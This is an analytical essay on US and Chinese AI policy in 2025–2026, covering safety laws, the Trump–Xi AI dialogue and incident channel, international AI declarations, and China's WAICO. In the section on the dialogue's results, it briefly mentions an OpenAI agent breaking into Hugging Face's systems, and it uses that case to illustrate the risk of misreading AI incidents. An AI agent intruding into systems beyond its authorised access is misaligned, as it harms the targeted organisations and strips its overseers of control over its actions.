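Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris, whose joint statement the United States refused to sign. He said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that safety concerns still counted and that governments should concentrate on the opportunity, although people often quote the line as if he had dismissed safety altogether. When a large company asks for safety regulation, Vance said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. This is a weak objection to the order that Trump had just revoked, because hardly any start-up could afford to train a model above the order's threshold.

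The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out how the administration meant to win what it called a race. The White House wanted to cut regulation and speed up the construction of data centres. It also told federal agencies to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and it wanted more research on how models work and how to control them, as well as tighter controls on chip exports. The plan includes a good deal of safety work, but government agencies do most of it, and companies take part voluntarily.

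This arrangement came under strain in spring 2026, when American companies had models that were exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the best known being Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported in May that the White House had gone back and forth for a month on how to regulate the release of such models, after denouncing such regulation for more than a year. The National Security Agency, which runs many American espionage campaigns, was already testing Mythos.

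After that the government withdrew Mythos and Fable, set up the voluntary 30-day review and hosted the September accord on safety audits. Trump's language did not change to match, but these steps are hard to reconcile with the view that Washington simply puts speed first. Taking a model off the market deprives its maker of sales and its customers of a tool, so the government put development second, at least for a time, whichever danger it had in mind. But companies cannot plan for a sudden withdrawal as they can for a published rule. A voluntary review also has the least effect on the developers who most need one, since they can decline it.

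### What the law requires

Few of these checks are legal duties. The table lists the main safety duties that are, with the revoked order for comparison.

| Rule | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Report the training and test results of the largest models to the federal government |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Binding on online platforms since May 2026 | Remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request |
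| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; report serious incidents to the state |
| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Protect users of companion chatbots, especially minors |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

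General laws on fraud, consumer protection and product liability also apply to AI companies. But the duties closest to those in the revoked order now come from state law, and California's are the most developed. SB 53 applies in full to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

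These companies must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. California requires more here than China's 2023 measures do, and its requirement is clearer than the European Act's. In other respects SB 53 is mild. It sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, and the largest fine, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the full rules cover.

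SB 243 resembles China's rules on AI companions. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. China requires more frequent reminders, and requires them for adults too.

The federal government and the states disagree about whether state AI laws should exist. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome in court. "The American position" usually means the president's, but a company in San Francisco also has to follow the laws of California, whose position is closer to Europe's.

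### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. Before the trip, American officials told reporters that they wanted to see whether the two countries should have a channel for discussing AI. The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. The dialogue would resume talks that officials had held in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Biden–Xi agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

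AI was a small part of what each side wanted from the Beijing meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on "strategic stability" as an attempt to extend the trade war truce, gain time, and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more hopeful and argues that the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

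The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks between He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

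Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing did not use it when it announced the agreement. The American name is misleading, because Trump uses it for AI of any kind, not only the superintelligence that worries Zeng Yi.

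The leaders also described their aims differently. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In choosing leadership over new guardrails, he openly accepted a trade-off that Chinese leaders prefer not to discuss directly.

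### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which governments had to manage very carefully. He then said that the United States opposed and would not allow a certain kind of regulation in any form, or anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

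News reports disagree on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. "Robust" appears in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, and in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which quotes the White House press pool, the small group of reporters who cover an event for all the others. The Associated Press report by Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), uses "globalist", as do Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) in Spanish and Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) in Turkish.

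Trump probably said "globalist" rather than "robust". More of the reports have "globalist", and the two that have "robust" may both come from the pool report. "Globalist" is also one of his favourite insults and suits a speech to foreign leaders, while "robust" is normally praise and would be an odd word for rules he dislikes. If he said "globalist", he was mainly rejecting international rules, not strong rules of any kind, as "robust" would imply. Domestic measures such as the 30-day review are consistent with that reading. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the rest of his sentence is broad.

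Xi also adjusted his message to his audience. He told the APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries. To Trump he proposed that the two countries work together on the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) called the two leaders' approaches contrasting. They did differ on whether countries should make rules together, but Trump also warned of risks that day, and Xi also promoted growth.

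Three days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department had extended its licensing of advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there that they could not buy at home. The US government is willing to regulate AI when the danger is a foreign rival, even if American chip companies lose some sales. In Chinese, both this rule and a safety test would count as *anquan*. The American debate treats them as separate issues, so Trump can oppose AI regulation in the same week that his government tightens chip controls.

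### What the dialogue has produced

So far the dialogue has produced an agreed channel for incidents, a stated intention to compare testing methods, and a principle about military decisions. Bessent described the first two in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

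Xiao Qian, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection, argues that a misunderstanding would be dangerous because, as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an agent like the one from OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead got into a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them. A call from Washington might have calmed them, but only if the American government already knew what had happened, was willing to admit it, and was believed.

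Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for an alert matters because companies constantly find faults in their models. If it is low, most alerts will be trivial, and if it is high, each government can decide that its own embarrassing incident does not qualify. The channel would not require either country to slow down or reveal how its models work, which is probably why it was among the first things they could agree on.

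Comparing tests before release would be more valuable and more difficult. Sharing a thorough method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid would also show the other side something about how to attack one. Axios pointed out that both governments are testing frontier models for their own offensive cyber operations. Each would therefore be asking the other to limit work it does itself.

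Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed judging the talks by whether China sends technical experts. She said that in the meetings under Biden, Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge and used the sessions mainly to gather information about the United States. The September session does not clearly pass her test, because the officials named in public accounts were trade negotiators. This was true of both sides, and neither Bessent nor He Lifeng is a specialist in AI safety. Technical staff may have attended without being mentioned. Including the dialogue in the trade talks also makes it vulnerable, because either side can suspend it the next time they quarrel over tariffs.

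The military principle comes from the account of the Shenzhen meeting that Bessent gave CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than the Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear weapons but is much less definite. A person who spends five seconds approving a machine's list of targets is "involved", and Bessent did not explain which actions are "major". Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, had suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, starting with unofficial talks on which ones to include. That would be slower, but it would give officers a rule they could apply.

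Neither the United States nor China has been keen to bind itself on military AI generally. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. In February, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI, and 35 of them endorsed its declaration. Neither the United States nor China did. The United States had endorsed the declaration at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, and China had not, so their positions now match mainly because Washington changed its own.

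### The danger of losing the lead

American officials argue that falling behind China would itself be a safety problem. Advanced AI is useful for attack, and a government or criminal group with the best models could find weaknesses before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate parts of a campaign against about 30 organisations. In the officials' view, if China will not slow down, American caution would change only who gets the strongest systems first. Bessent concluded in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

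A supporter of American leadership could also make the argument in terms of safety in its ordinary sense. A country that is well ahead can stop and test, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, while one that is level with its rival feels it cannot. On this view, Washington has to win the lead first so that it can give up some of it for safety later.

This is a good argument for having a lead but a weaker one for refusing safeguards to keep it, because a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses part of it for safety. A safeguard's effect on the lead can be partly calculated. The British institute estimates that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by four to seven months on narrow cyber tasks. If every American company held each new model back for 30 days, the gap would shrink by about a month, to between three and six months. The delays would not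 accumulate, because the companies could train the next model while they waited. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying the outputs of American models, as the White House says, the delay would slow them too, since they can't copy a model before they can use it.

The calculation suggests that the lead is large enough to allow for the kind of review the White House already offers on a voluntary basis. Still, losing a month out of four is not trivial, and the figures cover only one kind of task. A much longer test, or a cap on computing power, would reduce the lead further.

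The accusation of copying is another problem for the American argument. Months before he accused Moonshot, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" theft of American frontier AI by Chinese entities, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). To the extent that he is right, each American advance also speeds up China, so going faster does less to widen the gap. Protecting the models better would then do more for the American lead than cutting safety rules.

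American critics also suspect that China calls for rules to slow its rivals. This could be true even if individual Chinese officials are acting in good faith. The same agreement could restrain the United States more than China, because American companies that break a promise have more to fear from courts, journalists and former employees than Chinese companies do. Hart's complaint about the earlier talks and CSIS's account of Xi's aims in May both fit this suspicion.

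China's conduct in September fits less well with a plan to slow the United States through talk of safety. Beijing had little to lose by encouraging the American executives who wanted a slower pace, but it dismissed the idea. This evidence against such a plan is not strong, because the slowdown that Amodei wanted would have bound China as well, and a country that is behind has little reason to preserve the current gap.

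The American argument is also nearly the same as Xi's warning about falling behind. If the argument justifies fewer safeguards in Washington, it justifies fewer in Beijing too, and each government's response makes the other's fear more reasonable. An American official can answer that the Chinese government is authoritarian, and Vance warned the Paris summit against relying on such governments for technology. That difference is a serious reason to prefer an American lead, but it does not make an untested model safer for the people who use it.

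### China's reply

Xiao replies that Washington treats AI as a contest when it also creates risks that cross borders. A pathogen designed with AI's help would threaten both countries, whoever built the model. Xiao thinks that if Americans see every Chinese advance as a loss, working together on safety becomes politically difficult just when both countries most need it. Sun would like the two to regard each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. In an essay written before the Beijing summit, Xiao asked for joint discussions of safety testing and better channels for reporting major incidents. These proposals were practical, since by November the two governments had agreed to the channels and expected to begin the discussions.

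However, Xiao mainly asks Washington to change its attitude. The essay presents China as open to dialogue and says little about why Americans distrust it. It does not address the accusations of hacking and copying, or how either side could check that the other was keeping a promise. Sun, by contrast, accepts that the two countries lack trust and that verification is a problem, so he recommends starting with subjects less sensitive than weapons.

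The controls on chips are China's most concrete complaint. Li Qiang raised them openly in 2025, but in Shenzhen Xi raised them only indirectly, by calling for open trade and open technology. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, observed that Xi did not mention export controls, Nvidia or the United States (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*). Chen thought Xi had still made clear that China wanted other countries to see it as a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington.

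The complaint is partly fair, because the controls do not distinguish between dangerous and harmless uses. A Chinese company that wants chips to test its models more carefully faces the same limits as one that wants to build weapons. American officials also do not hide that they want to stay ahead. But the events of 2026 give little support to the stronger claim that the controls prevent cooperation on safety. The two governments set up their dialogue while the controls were in force, and they met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. Beijing seems to have decided that it could talk about safety while objecting to the controls.

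Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they had ordered very few because China was building its own supply. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China's complaint is less about how many chips it can get this year than about whether a foreign government can cut them off, the danger Xi described in 2016. A more generous licence would do little to ease that fear, because Washington could withdraw it. The controls may slow China for now, but they also push it to build an industry that Washington could not restrict.

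## International AI declarations from Bletchley Park to the Shanghai organisation

Governments had been agreeing on texts about AI for three years when Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed international rules for it. Few of these texts create legal duties, so they are weak evidence of what a government will do at home. But they do record what each government was willing to sign alongside its rivals, and they show little sign of a split between a cautious West and an impatient rest of the world.

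Britain started a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next ones. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, passed resolutions on AI in 2024. China published its own proposals and turned one of them into an organisation, WAICO, in July 2026.

| Text | Sponsor | Who joined or stayed out | On safety | On development | Binding? |
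|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | China | China's own proposal, with no signatories | Human control; testing according to risk | Equal weight with *anquan*; no blocs or coercion to hold other countries back | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and Kenya | Frontier models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm | Help for developing countries to build capacity | No |
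| UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | Consensus; China co-sponsored it | Safeguards throughout a system's life; respect for human rights | Wider access; use of AI for the UN's development goals | No |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | China | Consensus; the United States co-sponsored it | A general aim, with little detail | Training, technology and finance for developing countries | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Safe and trustworthy AI, with little on extreme risks | Narrower digital divides; less concentrated markets | No |
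| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | China | China's own proposal, with no signatories | Risk assessment; sharing information about threats | Computing power, data, open source and training | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States and China | Secure and trustworthy AI, by voluntary means | Affordable access, skills and growth | No |
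| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | China | 29 countries at first and 38 by November; not the United States or the EU | Members should address risks together | Supply of AI to members, training and open source | Yes, once in force, but mainly on how the organisation runs |

### What the signatures show

Britain devoted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the dangers of frontier models, so a government that cared only about deployment had little reason to attend. China signed the summit's declaration, as did India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The declaration also discusses helping developing countries build AI capacity, so even the text most closely associated with safety covers development as well.

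The Bletchley declaration required nothing of the governments that signed it. The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024 came a little closer to a commitment. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks would become severe. Several developing countries signed, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but China took part in the meeting without signing. At the same summit, the leaders of ten mostly rich countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusion as connected goals, which is similar to Xi's formula.

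Of the two UN resolutions of 2024, the American one has more on safeguards and human rights, and the Chinese one has more on training and technology for poorer countries. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the Chinese text as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed by consensus. Consensus means only that no country objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, but a deep disagreement over whether safety or development comes first would probably have led at least one country to ask.

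In August 2025 the assembly agreed to create a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The law professor Magliveras (2026) thinks little of substance has come from the UN, and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

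The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance complained in his speech there about too much regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. China signed, along with France, Germany and India, so Western governments were split.

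A year later the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose measures are voluntary. Washington also wanted to promote American technology at the summit. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, saying that the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips up. By then the American and Chinese delegations were competing for the same customers, and neither was advising them to delay adopting AI.

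The summits' titles changed from safety (Bletchley) to action (Paris) to impact (New Delhi), which is the best evidence in the record that governments lost interest in safety. But France, which wanted investment, chose the second title, and India, which wanted access, chose the third, so the change doesn't reflect a split between rich and poor countries or between China and the West.

### Equal weight in China's texts

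China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced two weeks before Bletchley, states in its second paragraph that countries should follow the principle of 发展和安全并重, giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. This wording is from the Chinese text that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. Xi repeated the phrase in Shanghai in 2026.

The phrase just before it concerns a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan* (共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观). Chinese diplomats use this expression mainly about relations between states, to mean that no country should make itself secure at another's expense. Readers who know the expression will take *anquan* here to include freedom from foreign pressure as well as freedom from faulty machines. Other parts of the initiative cover AI safety in the ordinary English sense, including human control and testing,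 so the text supports both readings.

The formula has spread through groups where China has influence. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include Russia, India and Pakistan, agreed that international AI regulation should "consistently uphold a balance between development and security", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India, which competes with China for leadership of the developing world, has therefore endorsed something close to China's formula. This was easy to endorse because the leaders did not specify how anyone should strike the balance.

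### Exclusion as a harm

Developing countries have their own reasons for wanting development in these texts. Iraq explained them at the UN in August 2025, speaking for the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, its representative said AI could transform public services, education and health, but that the benefits depended on fair access and on keeping gaps between countries from widening. The representative also wanted developing countries to participate fully in shaping the rules, and the rules to take account of AI's social, cultural and ethical effects. Denmark, speaking for the EU, supported the same resolution and expected it to help developing countries in particular.

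Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made a similar case in Paris, where he co-chaired the summit. He accepted that governance had to deal with risks and build trust, but said it also had to ensure access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said that Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up once again. African governments issued a declaration there that included plans for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

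These statements contain an argument about harm. Safety assessments normally cover the harm that using an AI system could cause. They rarely count the harm people suffer because they cannot use one, such as undiagnosed illnesses and storms that arrive without warning. If both kinds of harm count, the right amount of caution depends on what people already have without the system.

Suppose a diagnostic tool detects 60 of every 100 serious cases. In a hospital where doctors already detect 80, replacing them with the tool would harm patients. In a village clinic with no doctor, where staff detect 20, the tool would find 40 more, and those cases would be missed for as long as the clinic waited for a better version. A regulator in the hospital's country could reasonably ban the tool, but the village would be worse off if its government copied the ban. The example shows why "safety first" can mean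 different things in places with the same concern for patients, though it leaves out false alarms, which can be a serious problem for a clinic that has nowhere to send patients for a second test.

The argument is much weaker for harms that cross borders. A village gains nothing from a model that can design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and it may be less able to recover if someone else uses one. A poor health service also does not justify accepting a tool that nobody has tried on local patients, because some kind of test is needed to know that the tool detects 60 cases in 100.

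Developing countries also worry that rules written by rich states will preserve those states' lead. An opinion article in Asia Times describes them as "long accustomed to being AI rule-takers rather than rule-makers". Such rules could preserve that lead because fixed compliance costs favour large companies, most of which are in rich countries, and because technical standards tend to reflect the products of whoever drafts them. Exclusion from writing the rules can also be a safety problem, since a company that has to test its model in English, French and German may never find out how it behaves in Hausa or Bengali.

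Some AI rules do more than others to preserve a lead. The European and Californian duties for the most capable models apply only above amounts of computing that hardly any developer in a poor country could afford, so they burden the leading developers rather than a small company in Nairobi. American chip controls are a better example of a rule that preserves a lead. The licensing that the United States extended in November 2026 covers data centres in Indonesia and Brazil, which had joined WAICO four months earlier. However, these controls are meant to protect national security and would exist even without concern about AI accidents.

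Limits on open-weight models are a harder case because there are real safety reasons for them, but they would also hurt poorer countries. A rule that stopped companies from publishing models capable of cyberattacks would take the cheapest strong models away from countries that cannot pay American prices. A government could reduce the conflict by letting companies publish such models after a delay and a test, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but no choice would satisfy everyone.

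China also benefits from warning developing countries about lock-in and offering itself as the remedy, because its own models and standards could create the dependence that Kendra Schaefer described.

### Whether safety helps poorer countries adopt AI

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) dispute the idea that safety is a luxury for the rich. They argue that the poorest states would suffer most from AI failures because they have the fewest resources to absorb them. They also think that the Kigali declaration, though ambitious, paid comparatively little attention to large-scale risks.

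Wiaterek and colleagues' figures on the cost of failure vary in quality. They state that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their combined output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. These figures are inconsistent, because Africa's output that year was well over two trillion dollars, and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of that. Costa Rica is a better example. In 2022 criminals locked the computers of more than 20 government agencies there and demanded a ransom. By Wiaterek and colleagues' account, the attack cost the economy about 2.4% of a year's output. This ordinary attack, made without advanced AI, shows how much a small state can lose to bad computer security. Better AI could make such attacks more common, but the main defence is secure government networks rather than tests of AI models.

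They also draw on older technologies. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on a nuclear power station at Bataan that never produced electricity, and they blame a failure to consider local risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, includes safety in the training and equipment it provides to countries that want nuclear technology. The Bataan case supports their argument, since most of the money had been spent before doubts about safety, among other things, stopped the project. The argument resembles Yao Xu's case for building safeguards in from the start. Most AI projects are much cheaper to abandon than a reactor, though, so the lesson applies best to large systems such as a national identity database or an automated welfare office.

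M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, is their example of safeguards winning customers. People trusted it with their money because it was secure and backed by respected institutions, and it grew quickly. But its history also supports deploying first. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 without a specific law for mobile money, and detailed regulations followed years later. From the start, however, one simple rule required the operator to keep customers' money in a trust at commercial banks. The case therefore supports having a few well-chosen safeguards at launch, but it is little evidence of whether a long list would have helped.

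Wiaterek and colleagues concede that public trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority, their term for developing countries. If so, distrust is probably not what keeps people there from using AI, which weakens the argument from trust. Kagame and Modi complained of a shortage of money, chips and skills. Safety tests supply none of these, although predictable rules may attract some investors. Where trust is already high, safeguards are needed more to ensure that AI systems deserve it than to persuade people to trust them.

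The argument is strongest on losses. A country with one national hospital network and little money for repairs has good reason to check a system before depending on it, even if its people are eager to use it. This doesn't refute the argument about exclusion. The village clinic should have the tool soon, and the ministry should test it before putting it in every clinic.

### WAICO's members

WAICO is China's attempt to give developing countries a permanent organisation for AI. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The first members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Magliveras lists South Africa, Kenya and most of the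 Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) among the first members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

In November a ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38, Yicai reported. That total matches the public announcements if the original 29 did not include China, as some news reports suggested. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) counts China as one of the 29. If so, the public announcements omit one later signatory.

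The 38 countries make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. No Western country or close Western ally is among them, and India's World, an Indian outlet, expects none to join. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, is a partial exception. None of these accounts names India, so it seems to have stayed out too. India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains launched in late 2025, whose members also include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and the Philippines. Ng and Chan quote George Chen of The Asia Group describing WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

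The membership still doesn't form a bloc that has chosen development over safety. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed at both Bletchley and Shanghai. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but that is now out of date because some have since signed. More broadly, he expected these governments to deal with China, the United States and the EU at the same time and take what was useful from each, and that view holds up better.

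Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes the United States' absence to its hostility to regulation and the EU's to the AI Act, which it considers unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. The first explanation is plausible, although the White House would hardly have joined any Chinese-led body. The second is less convincing, because the aims in WAICO's agreement include "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI and would fit EU policy. European governments more likely stayed out because China was leading it.

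### What the organisation can do

Magliveras has gone through the founding agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: making AI available to all with people at the centre, creating fair conditions for its development, closing the gap in access, and addressing risks together. It deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are more revealing than its purposes, because they describe its work:

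- matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it
- training people and building capacity
- coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards
- joint research and open-source work
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

None of these is specifically about safety. Members could pursue it through common rules and standards, but the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not require WAICO to test models, investigate accidents or warn members about dangerous systems. The aims include both development and safety, but most of the practical work is on development, which fits poorly with a formula that promises them equal weight.

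A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could pass a decision. China could therefore be outvoted, although hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology will probably give it more influence than its one vote does.

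Magliveras worries most about the organisation's early period. The agreement takes effect once only three countries have ratified it, so a few members could set up the organisation and write its procedures before others join. With three members, two would be enough for a meeting. He calculates that one vote could then carry a decision, but this would happen only if the other country abstained, because two-thirds of two votes is more than one. His broader concern is still reasonable. In November, China became the first country to ratify, and a country that joins a year later may find the important early choices already made.

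WAICO's members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, with ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn income from its projects and accept money from companies and individuals, provided the Council approves the gifts and they do not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that both coordinates technical standards and introduces buyers to suppliers. The rule against distortion is meant to prevent abuse, but members that want cheap AI will not be eager to refuse a gift from one of its suppliers.

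The agreement will bind members to pay their dues, and a member that leaves must give at least a year's notice and pay what it still owes. Magliveras thinks WAICO might later produce binding rules on AI itself, which could then influence the UN. That would be a large step, because governments have so far avoided binding rules on AI almost everywhere else. He notes that even the Council of Europe's AI convention of September 2024, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, had no ratifications by August 2026.

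### Doubts about its purpose

China's offers are WAICO's main attraction. Xi announced the training places and the weather-warning system the day after the signing, and the foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended both the signing and Xi's speech, and told the audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was endorsing wider participation, which China can fairly claim to offer, but the remark was awkward at the launch of an organisation that one country designed.

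Critics disagree about what China wants from the organisation. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, sees an attempt to make state control of information look normal. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), comments collected by a Central European institute for Asian studies, he argues that an organisation can change international practice by training officials and setting standards, even if few governments accept its principles. Basu is similarly concerned that a Chinese language model might refuse to discuss the right to protest wherever people use it. The Chinese tests of political answers make this fear realistic for models used as supplied, though a government that runs an open-weight model can retrain it if it has the staff.

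Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, doubts that WAICO's main purpose is to set norms. She thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries, and that it could give Beijing a dependable group of supporters at the UN. China and Zambia already lead a larger group there, made up of about 80 countries and UN bodies, on building AI capacity. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the technology than through documents. The list of functions supports her reading better than Caster's because it puts supplying members with AI first, but the two readings are compatible.

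Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University compares China's new AI agenda with the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed and built ports, railways and power plants abroad. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, he suggests that open-source cooperation could extend that model to digital infrastructure. A data centre, like a port, can be useful to the country that receives it but leave it dependent on whoever maintains it.

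The supply of cheap Chinese models may also not last. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that a company cannot charge high prices for a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies may spread their technology widely and still earn too little to keep up. Kimi K3's tighter licence suggests that at least one company has already recognised this problem. The agreement gives developing countries that join WAICO for cheap open models no guarantee that anyone will keep publishing them.

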